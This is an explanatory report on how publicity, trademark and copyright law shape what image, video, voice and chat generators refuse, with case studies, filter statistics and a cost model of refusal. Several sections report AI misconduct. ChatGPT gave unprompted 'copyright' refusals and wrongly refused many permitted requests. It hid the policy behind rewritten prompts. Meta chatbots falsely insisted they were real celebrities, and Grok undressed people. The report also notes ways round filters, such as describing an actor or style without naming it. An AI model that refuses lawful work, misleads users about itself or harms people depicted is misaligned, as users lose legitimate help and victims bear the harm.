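# Likeness, voice and style: how uncertain rights shape what generative models refuse

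## Rights in a face, a voice and a style, and the points where a model can refuse

Generative AI models turn a written request into a picture, a recording or a film, and the result can resemble a real person or the work of a living artist. A person's likeness is any depiction by which people can recognise them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "digital replica" for an image or recording that realistically but falsely depicts an individual, with or without that individual's permission. An artist's style is the recurring manner of their work, as distinct from any one drawing or song. US law treats faces, voices and styles differently, mostly through state rules older than the technology, and the companies that build the models have largely had to decide for themselves which requests to refuse.

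### From privacy to publicity

The right of publicity is a person's right, mostly under US state law, to control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice and other marks of identity. It grew out of the right of privacy, which the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for in 1890 as a right "to be let alone". Courts were slow to accept it. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a girl whose portrait had appeared on advertising posters without her consent. The decision caused an outcry, and the state legislature passed a privacy statute the following year.

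That statute helped people who wanted to stay out of advertisements much more than people who wanted to be paid for appearing in them. A federal appeals court faced this gap in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing-gum makers. Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players that gave it the exclusive use of their photographs to sell gum. Its rival Topps knew about the contracts and got players to sign with it as well. Topps argued that privacy law protected only a player's feelings, which he could not transfer to a company. On this view, Haelan had bought little more than the players' promise not to sue it.

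Judge Jerome Frank (1953), writing for the majority in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, held that a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from any right of privacy, and may grant it exclusively to someone else. He wrote that actors and ballplayers would "feel sorely deprived" if they were no longer paid for the use of their faces on buses and trains, and that the exposure itself did not hurt them. Frank suggested calling this a "right of publicity", and the name is still used.

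A gum company stood to gain from the new right. In her 2018 book on the subject, the law professor Jennifer Rothman argues that the right "got off track" when it stopped being personal and became a kind of property that someone other than the person can buy or take. Her point also applies to digital replicas, since an heir or a studio may hold the power to license or forbid one.

By 2020, 35 states recognised the right in some form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024). *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) still uses that count. The states agree on little beyond the core. Some confine the right to advertising, while others extend it to any use that benefits the user commercially, such as a video-game character based on a real athlete. Many let anyone sue, famous or not, and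 Rothman notes that many also allow claims over news reporting and political campaigns. A few protect something close to the whole persona, the set of traits by which the public recognises a person. Courts have allowed claims over a picture of a famous driver's racing car, the catchphrase "Here's Johnny", and a blonde robot that turned letters on a game-show set like the show's hostess, Vanna White.

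Newer statutes deal with replicas directly. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts eight states with laws on AI-made replicas of a voice or likeness, which also vary widely in scope. Tennessee's 2024 law covers simulated voices and applies to any unauthorised publication, whether or not it is advertising. There is still no federal right. A revised version of the NO FAKES Act, the main bill that would create one, reached the Senate calendar in the summer of 2026, according to the news pages of Rothman's state-by-state guide. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reported that in November the head of the talent agency CAA was still pressing Congress to pass it.

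Elsewhere, lawyers more often speak of personality rights, a broader group that includes rights of privacy and dignity. Britain is debating whether to adopt them. Bosher's *Beyond Copyright*, written for the Musicians' Union, examines why copyright may not be enough to protect British musicians. At the end of November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors demanded urgent action on deepfakes in an open letter, which The A.V. Club covered in *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*.

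### One advertisement, several claims

The right of publicity overlaps with other branches of law, and one example helps to distinguish them. In 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned fans that an advertisement for a dental plan used an AI replica of him without permission.

For a publicity claim, Hanks would generally need to show only that the advertiser used his identity to sell something without his consent. Trademark law protects the names and symbols that distinguish one seller's goods from another's, which a face seldom does. But the federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, also allows a claim of false endorsement, which would require Hanks to show that viewers were likely to think he backed the plan. A prominent disclaimer might defeat the false endorsement claim without defeating the publicity claim.

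Defamation requires a falsehood that damages someone's reputation, and a false claim that someone likes a dental plan is unlikely to do that. The related privacy claim of "false light" does not require damage to reputation, but the false impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and several states, including New York and Texas, do not recognise the claim.

Any copyright claim would normally belong to whoever photographed or filmed Hanks, and would exist only if the replica copied that material. Copyright protects an original work that its author has fixed in a lasting form. The statute expressly excludes ideas and methods, and courts put style in that category. Nobody authored a person's voice, so it is not a work, although a recording of it is.

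In 2023, a song called "Heart on My Sleeve" that imitated the singers Drake and The Weeknd drew over fifteen million views on social media before it was removed from YouTube. The Congressional Research Service explains that the removal was based on an alleged unlicensed sample from another recording. Imitating Drake's voice did not infringe copyright, but it might have infringed his right of publicity, provided that federal copyright law did not block the claim. Federal copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same ground, which lawyers call preemption. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that claims over a voice survive because a voice is outside copyright's subject matter.

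### Where a request can stop

A developer has four main ways to keep a model from producing a likeness or a style. Data exclusion leaves works, names, faces or voices out of the training data. Refusal is when the model itself declines a request, as it was trained to do. Two separate checks work outside the model: a prompt filter blocks a request before the system generates anything, and an output filter blocks the finished picture, clip or text before it reaches the user. Engineers can also alter a trained model so that it no longer produces a given person or style, which researchers call concept erasure.

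OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026), a safety document, describes how a current image generator combines several of these refusal points. Suppose a marketer at a shoe company types a request for a photorealistic picture of a named living actor lacing up the company's new running shoe, and attaches a photograph of the shoe.

OpenAI made the first decision that affects this request before the product existed, when it chose the training data. It used public internet material, data from partners, and material from users and from its own trainers and researchers. It filtered the data to reduce personal information and used classifiers to reduce harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors. The card mentions no removal of actors' faces or illustrators' pictures, and it does not discuss artists' styles. Removing such images from the training data would happen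 before anyone made a request, so it could not distinguish a shoe advert from a newspaper illustration of the same actor. A user may also get round the removal by uploading a photograph of the missing face.

Next, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI calls this stage "upstream refusals", though it functions as a prompt filter. The check can use the actor's name, the shoe and perhaps the word "advert". It cannot use the picture, which does not exist yet, or any endorsement contract the marketer's company may have. If the marketer leaves out the name and describes the actor by his most famous role, the check has to work out who he is.

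A second model, which handles both text and images, then examines everything that goes into the generator. Examining the inputs together helps because an innocent photograph and a short instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. This monitor adds little in the case of the shoe advert. If the marketer had attached a snapshot of the actor, it would have shown his face but not whether he had agreed.

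The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user gets it. This is the only point where the system has the resemblance itself to examine, so it is the only point where the system could catch a recognisable actor whom the prompt never named or hinted at. The monitor cannot tell from the pixels whether the picture will be used on a billboard or in a private slide deck, or whether the face belongs to the actor or to an unknown man who looks like him. If the picture passes, the system releases it with provenance metadata and an invisible watermark, which don't block any use but help others trace where the picture came from.

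The legality of the shoe advert depends most on whether the actor consented, and none of these stages has access to that information.

The prompt and image layers each catch some violations that the other misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April for the previous version, reports a test on 3,112 images from prompts written to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke the rules. The prompt layer would have caught 529 of these and the image layer 598. Together they would have caught 658, including 129 that only the image layer caught and 60 that only the prompt layer caught. The remaining 27 got past both.

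OpenAI published only the combined result for Images 2.5. One of the two models in the release, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, showed the user a forbidden picture in 1.09% of adversarial attempts, compared with 1.64% for the older version, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI did not report likeness separately in these figures. It grouped fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and attempts to trick the safeguards, in a category called "other".

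The figures also do not show how often the system blocks requests that OpenAI's own policy allows, an error known as over-refusal. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) measured this error on conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With the filters alone, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model's own trained refusals were active too, forbidden output fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The drop in forbidden output was small compared with the rise in wrongful refusals, although ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals because they do not write like professional testers.

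### Six test requests

The shoe advert is the plainest of six requests that strain the law and the safety checks in different places.

Suppose a cartoonist asks a model for a caricature of a serving senator asleep on a heap of lobbyists' cheques. The drawing would be a recognisable likeness, but it would fall outside the Copyright Office's definition of a digital replica because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Some state publicity statutes also exempt satire or commentary. A filter that checked only for the senator's name would block both the caricature and a forged photograph of the senator taking a bribe.

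Suppose a publisher asks a speech generator for a warm, unhurried narrator, names nobody, and gets a voice that happens to sound like a well-known broadcaster. A prompt filter would have nothing to detect. An output filter could catch the resemblance only by comparing the voice with recordings of the broadcaster, so somebody would have to keep a library of voices to protect. In the best-known soundalike case, which the singer Bette Midler brought against Ford in the 1980s, the advertiser had deliberately imitated her. The U.S. Copyright Office recommends a federal right under which liability would require actual knowledge that a recording replicates a particular individual, which the publisher would lack at least until someone complained.

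A café owner asks a generative model for a poster in the style of a living illustrator, and the result shows no real person and copies no particular picture. Copyright does not protect style, and state publicity statutes do not explicitly mention it, though the Copyright Office thinks they might protect a style that the public closely identifies with a performer. The illustrator's name is easy to detect in a prompt, but a careful description of the line, palette and lettering is much harder to trace to anyone.

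A history teacher might want a classroom film in which a dead civil-rights leader speaks. The Copyright Office counted 27 states with publicity rights that continue after death. These rights last 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps exploiting them. The governing law is often that of the state where the person lived at death. New York exempts documentaries and historical works from its rule on replicas of dead performers, but a civil-rights leader may not count as a performer. To assess the teacher's request, a prompt filter would need both biographical details and legal analysis.

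In the remaining request, a user uploads a photograph of a private person, perhaps a classmate, and asks the system to undress them. Publicity law fits badly because the user isn't selling anything and some states protect only identities with commercial value. False light fits better in states that recognise it. By January 2024, California and New York had also given victims of sexually explicit deepfakes a dedicated civil claim, and Georgia and Virginia had made such images a crime. The Copyright Office cites a 2023 finding that explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of the people in them were women.

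This case is easier for the safety checks than the shoe advert, because the photograph and the instruction arrive together and the combination shows the harm before the generator has drawn anything. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 do not cover undressing separately, but the safeguards around the Sunburst model blocked 89.1% of adversarial prompts for sexual content in general. Another 10.4% ended in a harmless picture, and 0.52% got through.

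## What developers refuse, and how the rules have changed

Developers write the rules that a generative model's filters enforce, and they have changed their rules on real people several times since 2023. OpenAI has published the fullest record of these changes. It initially blocked still images of all public figures and later allowed most of them, but it tightened its controls on video within three weeks of launch.

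### Public figures in pictures

In October 2023 OpenAI released DALL·E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT, with a ban on pictures of public figures. An early version had reliably drawn politicians and celebrities when users named them, and sometimes when users asked only for "a famous pop-star". During a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained a public figure, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Before the public release, the company added refusals in ChatGPT, a longer blocklist of names, and a classifier that removed public figures from finished images.

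ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before passing them to the image model. It changed "Kim Jong-un" to "a political leader" in a request for him playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, and "LeBron James" to "a professional basketball player". Removing names did not always prevent likenesses, because the early model sometimes drew famous people whom users had not explicitly requested. After the new safeguards were added, none of 500 machine-written test prompts for public figures produced an image of one. The ban made no exception for satire, so a cartoonist's request for a particular senator asleep would have led to a picture of an anonymous politician or a refusal.

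OpenAI reversed this rule on 25 March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. The addendum to the model's system card said that OpenAI would no longer block images of adult public figures, and that any who objected could opt out. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech. It still sought to block photorealistic images of famous children, along with erotic, hateful and some violent images of anyone. In a blog post quoted by BGR, Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote that another reason for the change was that the company did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'" to protect; the opt-out list left that decision to the people depicted.

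Uploaded photographs came under a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, required users to get a real person's explicit consent before editing a picture of them. A user therefore needed a senator's permission to add a nightcap to her photograph, but could ask the model to draw her in one from scratch unless she had opted out. The distinction makes more sense for private people, because a model can draw a senator from her name alone but usually needs a photograph to draw somebody's classmate. Requiring consent for uploads therefore covers people who would never think to fill in an opt-out form.

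### Artists' names and the Ghibli pictures

According to the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI also made the model refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, using a blocklist of living artists' names. ChatGPT's instructions, reproduced in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, were broader. They excluded any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, giving Picasso and Frida Kahlo, both long dead, as examples, but allowed Van Gogh and Klimt.

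ChatGPT had to replace an excluded artist's name with three adjectives for the style, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. If a user asked, it had to answer "I can't reference this artist" without mentioning the policy. The user could still receive something fairly close to a Picasso, but had no way to learn which rule had changed the request. The 100-year cutoff for excluding artists doesn't match any copyright rule about style.

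In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI kept refusing requests for images in the style of living artists. It called this a "conservative approach" for the current version while it learned how the creative community used the tool. The policy was tested within days, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showed off pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Users began turning their own photographs into Ghibli scenes, and one remade the trailer for *The Lord of the Rings* in the same style.

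Some users then received a message that ChatGPT could not use the Ghibli style because of copyright. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* initially reported this as a new restriction. In its tests, however, the site got warnings on some attempts and Ghibli pictures on others. It suggested that the language model might be producing the warnings without any instruction from OpenAI. OpenAI then said that it prevented images "in the style of individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles".

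Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed its best-known films, is a living artist. Under OpenAI's wording, the model should refuse a prompt that names him but accept one that names his studio, even if the two pictures would look the same. The rule therefore protects an illustrator who works alone under her own name better than it protects artists whose style the public knows by a company's name. Much of the rule's appeal may be that it is easy to apply, since nobody has to decide whether a picture's style belongs to Miyazaki, to his colleagues or to Japanese animation in general.

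### What OpenAI publishes now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule applies to all OpenAI products and expressly covers photorealistic images and voices. A use breaks it only if the person has not agreed and the result could pass as genuine. The wording is the same as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October of that year. The latest revision dealt mainly with other matters, such as the use of OpenAI's models to train rival ones.

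This test allows the caricature of the senator but not the forged photograph of her taking a bribe. On the same page, OpenAI also bans political campaigning, harassment, defamation and impersonation, so a newspaper cartoonist could generate the caricature, but a rival candidate's campaign could not generate the same one for a leaflet. The filter would have to infer who was making the request. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced a policy wrongly, and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to some restrictions.

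The policies contain no rule on artistic style. The closest rule bans attempts to infringe intellectual property rights, which doesn't cover imitating styles that copyright doesn't protect. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 and the September card for Images 2.5 both name more convincing deepfakes of real people as a new risk of greater realism. Neither mentions artists' styles, although the 2023 and 2025 cards each gave the subject its own heading. OpenAI may still refuse living artists' names, but users can't tell from either 2026 card.

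OpenAI has also changed how the system declines requests. It trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, whereas an older system might have drawn what the user asked for and relied on the output filter to block it. In this mode, 6.7% of the images drawn from adversarial prompts broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. Like DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, the technique may give a user with a lawful purpose a different picture from the one requested.

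These rules now apply to a very large number of images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, reports 4 billion a week across the company's products. In the DALL·E 3 trial, OpenAI reported that just under 2.6% of images included public figures. At that rate, about 100 million images a week would include them, but the trial's users were a small group of early testers, so the true number could be very different.

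Outside tests during the 2026 midterm campaign suggest that the written rules are a poor guide to what the generators refuse. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading falsehoods about candidates in 80% of cases. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reran the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Chatbots were much firmer in conversation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

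### Other image companies

Google's general policy on generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids deceptively impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure. It allows exceptions on educational, documentary or artistic grounds. Google's video filter seems to be stricter. In *FEEDBACK*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user quoted the message they got when the filter blocked a clip: "Sorry, we can't create videos with real people's names or likenesses". The user was trying to animate an AI-made figure, claimed the rights to it as the artist, and got the same result with no name in the prompt. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but the filter seems to have blocked this clip because the figure looked real, while the written policy forbids impersonation only when it is meant to deceive.

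xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, wrote a shorter rule. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 told users not to violate anyone's privacy or right of publicity, and not to depict people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. A rule against violating publicity rights adds nothing to the law, and it leaves the marketer with the shoe advert to work out which state's version applies. The sexual rule was clear, but it did not prevent a scandal a year later, when users had Grok undress photographs of women and children on the social network X. In January 2026 X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

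Midjourney, an independent image generator, was for years the most permissive of the large services on style. Its users routinely put artists' names in prompts to get a particular look. Its best-known restriction on likeness, introduced in March 2024 before the US presidential election, blocked only prompts for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Adobe took the opposite position on names. Contributors to its marketplace, Adobe Stock, can sell images, including AI-made ones. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026), updated in June, bars contributors of AI-made work from using the names of artists, known people or fictional characters in prompts, titles or keywords. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". Adobe trained its Firefly generator mainly on licensed pictures from Adobe Stock and on work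 whose copyright had expired, so it relies on data exclusion more than its rivals do.

The Adobe Stock rule applies to living and dead artists alike. Adobe may accept a photograph or an illustration that refers to an artist or a real person if the contributor offers it as illustrative editorial content, but it does not accept AI-made pictures with the same reference in that category. The rule covers what people may sell in the marketplace, not what they make for private use. Adobe can read a picture's title and keywords, but it would often have to take the contributor's word for the prompt, particularly when the picture came from another company's generator.

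### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes realistic video with sound, and an app for sharing the clips. Users could put themselves into videos and let friends put them into theirs (MPR News, 2025). The app was supposed to show living people only if they had opted in. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI also limited access at launch to invited users, blocked all video uploads and restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person.

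The dead had no such protection, and within days users had made clips of the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur, the painter Bob Ross and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Zelda Williams objected to videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reported that she wrote on Instagram that they were "NOT what he'd want".

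OpenAI changed its rule after users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that showed him making monkey noises during the "I Have a Dream" speech and fighting Malcolm X. King's estate complained, and by 17 October OpenAI had paused all depictions of him. The company acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025), but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likeness.

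King's daughter Bernice said that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness" (Fortune, 2025). She added that her father had never held elected office and that his image was not in the public domain. Her argument is strong against the clips with monkey noises. But the pause covered every depiction of King, so the history teacher who wanted him to speak in a classroom film lost access along with the people who had mocked him.

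The teacher could still have made the film about a less famous leader whose family had not written to OpenAI, because the rule depends on someone complaining. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* quoted a critic who pointed out that many dead people have no "well-known and well-resourced estates to represent them".

The opt-in rule for living people was meanwhile failing in practice. Users had made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union, an association of talent agents and two of the largest agencies, United Talent Agency and Creative Artists Agency. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported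 that the app would no longer let users make videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices. OpenAI's rules had required consent since the launch, so it was mainly promising Cranston better enforcement.

OpenAI thus had two rules for public figures in the same month. Users could ask ChatGPT for a still picture of an actor unless he had opted out, but they could ask Sora for a clip of him only if he had opted in. The company did not give a principle that explained the difference. Video with a voice is more convincing than a picture and competes more directly with what actors sell.

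OpenAI kept adding to Sora's controls over the winter. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* covered a note of 23 March 2026 describing the Sora team's likeness rules, audio controls and reporting tools. Every video also carried visible and invisible signs of its origin. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app.

### Voices and songs

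Developers of speech generators can avoid many disputes over likeness by offering only a fixed set of voices. When OpenAI introduced spoken conversation with GPT-4o in 2024, it limited the model to preset voices made with voice actors. The model could still produce other voices, and in rare cases during testing it had unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI therefore added an output filter that stopped the speech if the voice did not match an approved one.

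A company that offers preset voices can check for resemblance when it casts the actors instead of at every request. A publisher who wants a warm narrator can't get a famous broadcaster's voice by accident unless one of the presets already sounds like her. Disputes can still arise over a preset. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, although the company said it had recorded someone else.

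ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, so it cannot restrict customers to a few preset voices and instead blocks the cloning of particular people. In early 2024, soon after an automated phone call imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, the company introduced a list of "no-go voices", which began with candidates for president and prime minister in the United States and Britain. The system compares voices, so giving a false name does not get around it. However, a broadcaster is a less obvious choice for the list than a presidential candidate.

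Music generators have handled musicians' names much as DALL·E 3 handled painters' names. Udio, which generates whole songs with vocals from a text prompt, replaced a musician's name in the prompt with terms for genre and mood. Its competitor Suno, which record companies have sued over its training data, rejected prompts that contained an artist's name. Anyone who wanted to make another "Heart on My Sleeve" on either service would have had to describe Drake's sound without naming him.

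### Prose and chatbots

Written style is subject to the fewest rules. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists appeared only in its documents on image generators, and its usage policies contain no equivalent for authors. Its models may refuse to make a poster in a living illustrator's style, but no published OpenAI rule stops a user from asking for a short story in a living novelist's style. Copyright law treats visual and written style alike. OpenAI's general ban on infringing intellectual property still applies if the model reproduces a novelist's sentences.

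A chatbot that speaks as a real person raises a different problem, because it attributes to that person things they never said. OpenAI bans impersonation in the same line of its policies as fraud, scams and spam, which suggests that the company is mainly concerned with deception. A pupil who interviews a simulated Abraham Lincoln is not deceived. The harder cases involve a living person and a user who may come to believe the character is real.

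In 2023 Meta launched chatbots with the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner, who had agreed to take part, and it dropped them the following year. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms also hosted flirtatious chatbots in the names of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Users had built many of these with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift.

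The bots often insisted they were the real celebrities. When Reuters asked some of them for intimate pictures, they produced photorealistic images of the women in lingerie or in the bath. Meta said its rules banned direct impersonation and sexually suggestive images of public figures but allowed celebrity characters labelled as parody. Some of the bots had no such label. Meta removed about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published its story.

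A parody label is a weak safeguard in a conversation. A reader sees a cartoon and its caption together, but someone who has talked to a bot for an hour may have forgotten a label at the top of the page, especially if the bot keeps denying that it is a parody. The bots on Meta's platforms also combined text with pictures, so one conversation was subject to separate rules on impersonation, parody and sexual images. Meta didn't enforce any of them until a reporter called.

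### Who may appear, and where

The table sets out the main rules by product and date.

| Developer and product | Real people | Artists' styles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | No public figures | No living artists; ChatGPT's instructions also excluded artists active in the past 100 years |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o images (March 2025) | Adult public figures unless they opt out | No individual living artists; studio styles allowed |
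| OpenAI, all products (November 2026) | Anyone who consents; others only if the result could not confuse authenticity | No rule in the usage policies |
| Google, generative AI policy (December 2024) | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Not part of the impersonation rule |
| xAI, Grok (January 2025 and January 2026) | No violation of publicity rights; no pornographic likenesses; later, no editing of real people into revealing clothing | Not part of the likeness rules |
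| Midjourney (March 2024) | Biden and Trump blocked before the election | Artists' names accepted |
| Adobe, AI-made work on Adobe Stock (June 2026) | No names of known people in prompts, titles or keywords | No artists' names and no "in the style of" |
| OpenAI, Sora 2 (October 2025) | Living people only if they opt in; historical figures allowed, with King blocked after his estate complained | Not part of the likeness rules |
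| OpenAI, GPT-4o speech (2024) | Preset voices only | Not applicable |
| ElevenLabs (2024) | Cloning blocked for listed political candidates | Not applicable |
| Udio (2024) | Musicians' names removed from prompts | Genre and mood terms replace the name |
| Meta, chatbots (August 2025) | Celebrity characters allowed as labelled parody; no direct impersonation | Not applicable |

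## How doubt about the law becomes a refusal

A developer deciding whether to serve a request treats the law mainly as a possible cost. The developer pays if someone sues, while the user gets most of the benefit from the output. A simple model of this choice shows why a cautious developer would refuse many lawful requests and might still serve some harmful ones.

### The developer's calculation

Let p be the chance that a request leads to a legal claim, L the cost of that claim to the developer, and b what the developer gains by serving the request. The developer does better by refusing when p × L exceeds b.

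Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million requests for a picture of a named actor leads to a claim, and that each claim costs the developer $500,000 in legal fees and settlement. The expected cost is 50 cents a request. If the developer earns 5 cents from each picture, it loses an average of 45 cents on each request it serves. It would break even only if the chance of a claim fell to one in ten million.

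Much of L is the cost of defending the case, which the developer may have to bear even if it wins. A hopeless claim is fairly cheap to defend because a judge can dismiss it early, but a claim that depends on an open legal question can last for years. Doubt about the law is therefore enough to raise the cost of producing a lawful picture.

A developer deciding whether to refuse a request does not directly weigh the user's benefit or the depicted person's harm. A cartoonist might sell a caricature of a sleeping senator for $300, but a developer that charges a flat subscription earns no more from it than from any other image. The harm to an actor in a fake advertisement matters to the developer only if it makes the actor more likely to sue or raises the damages he could win.

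A developer may refuse harmless requests because its prompt filter can't tell them from harmful ones. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 requests naming an actor are harmless, and that the other is for a fake endorsement with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a $500,000 claim. Serving all 1,000 would earn the developer $50 and cost it an expected $500. Serving only the harmless ones would earn it $49.95 at almost no risk, but the filter would have to pick out the fake endorsement. If it can't, refusing all 1,000 is cheaper than serving them.

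### One ruling, many outputs

An open legal question is worse for a developer than many small, separate risks, even when the expected cost is the same. Suppose a company serves 100 million such requests a year. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a claim, the company can expect about 100 claims costing $50 million in total, and the number will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. It can budget for that or buy insurance.

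Now suppose that all 100 million pictures depend on one unsettled point of law. There is a 1% chance that a court will rule against the company, and if it does, each picture will cost the company $50. The expected cost is still $50 million, but the actual bill will be either nothing or $5 billion. The company can take little reassurance from years without a claim, because the ruling would also apply to many pictures it had already made.

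The California Court of Appeal faced a question of this kind in *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc* (2008), a case about autographs. The state's main publicity statute, *Civil Code section 3344*, sets minimum damages of $750. A company had named William Miller as one of its experts on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his consent. The trial judge accepted that the minimum applied to each certificate, which would have come to $10,545,000, but the appeal court held that Miller had a single claim and that his minimum was $750.

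On that reasoning, a company whose generator draws the same senator thousands of times may owe her only one minimum payment. If the generator draws thousands of different people, each of them has a separate claim.

### People who cannot afford to sue

The same calculation gives too little protection to people who are unlikely to sue. Suppose p is still one in a million, but the request is to undress a classmate in a photograph. She has no endorsement fees to lose, so assume her claim would cost the developer $40,000. The expected cost is 4 cents and the gain is 5 cents, so the developer makes a cent by producing the picture, even if it does her $20,000 of harm.

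She may also be much less likely than a film star to bring a claim. She has to find out that the picture exists, work out whom to sue and persuade a lawyer to take the case. California lets the winning side recover its legal fees, which might attract a lawyer to a strong claim. But if she lost, she could owe the developer's fees as well as her own.

The litigation over images in which Grok undressed people shows some of the other burdens. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* described four people who were fighting xAI's attempt to move their case to Texas and trying to stay anonymous. On 30 July 2026, a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI remain pseudonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

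Class actions can help by combining claims that nobody could afford to bring alone. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, described a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued three weeks later. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent, Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reported, and her claims include one under California's publicity statute. If the court accepts the class, xAI will face the kind of all-or-nothing liability that makes developers cautious about celebrities.

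### Three states, three rules

A developer that serves the whole country has to estimate p under dozens of laws. California's statute covers a person who "knowingly uses" someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising without prior consent. Besides the minimum damages, the victim can recover the profits from the use, and a court may add punitive damages. If a court orders the user to take the material down, the usual deadline is two business days. A developer could add a name to a blocklist in that time but probably couldn't retrain a model.

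The California statute exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law*, the statute also covers only a person's actual voice, not imitations, so a singer with a soundalike complaint has to rely on the state's judge-made law.

Tennessee chose the opposite rule on imitation. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, covers any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", but those who publish a voice or likeness are liable only if they know the person did not authorise it. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, Rothman's guide to state laws, describes the act's extension to non-commercial uses as a significant expansion that only the First Amendment appears to limit. A record company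 with an exclusive contract can also sue on its artist's behalf.

The act lists exceptions for news, comment, satire and parody, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". A developer that wants to rely on the satire exception must therefore first decide whether the First Amendment protects the use.

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law prohibit unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, portrait, picture or voice. In July 2025 a federal court held that these sections could cover an AI clone of a living person's voice. A publisher whose synthetic narrator happens to sound like a famous broadcaster would face a different rule in each state. California's statute would probably not apply, Tennessee's would depend on what the publisher knew, and New York's on whether listeners could recognise the broadcaster.

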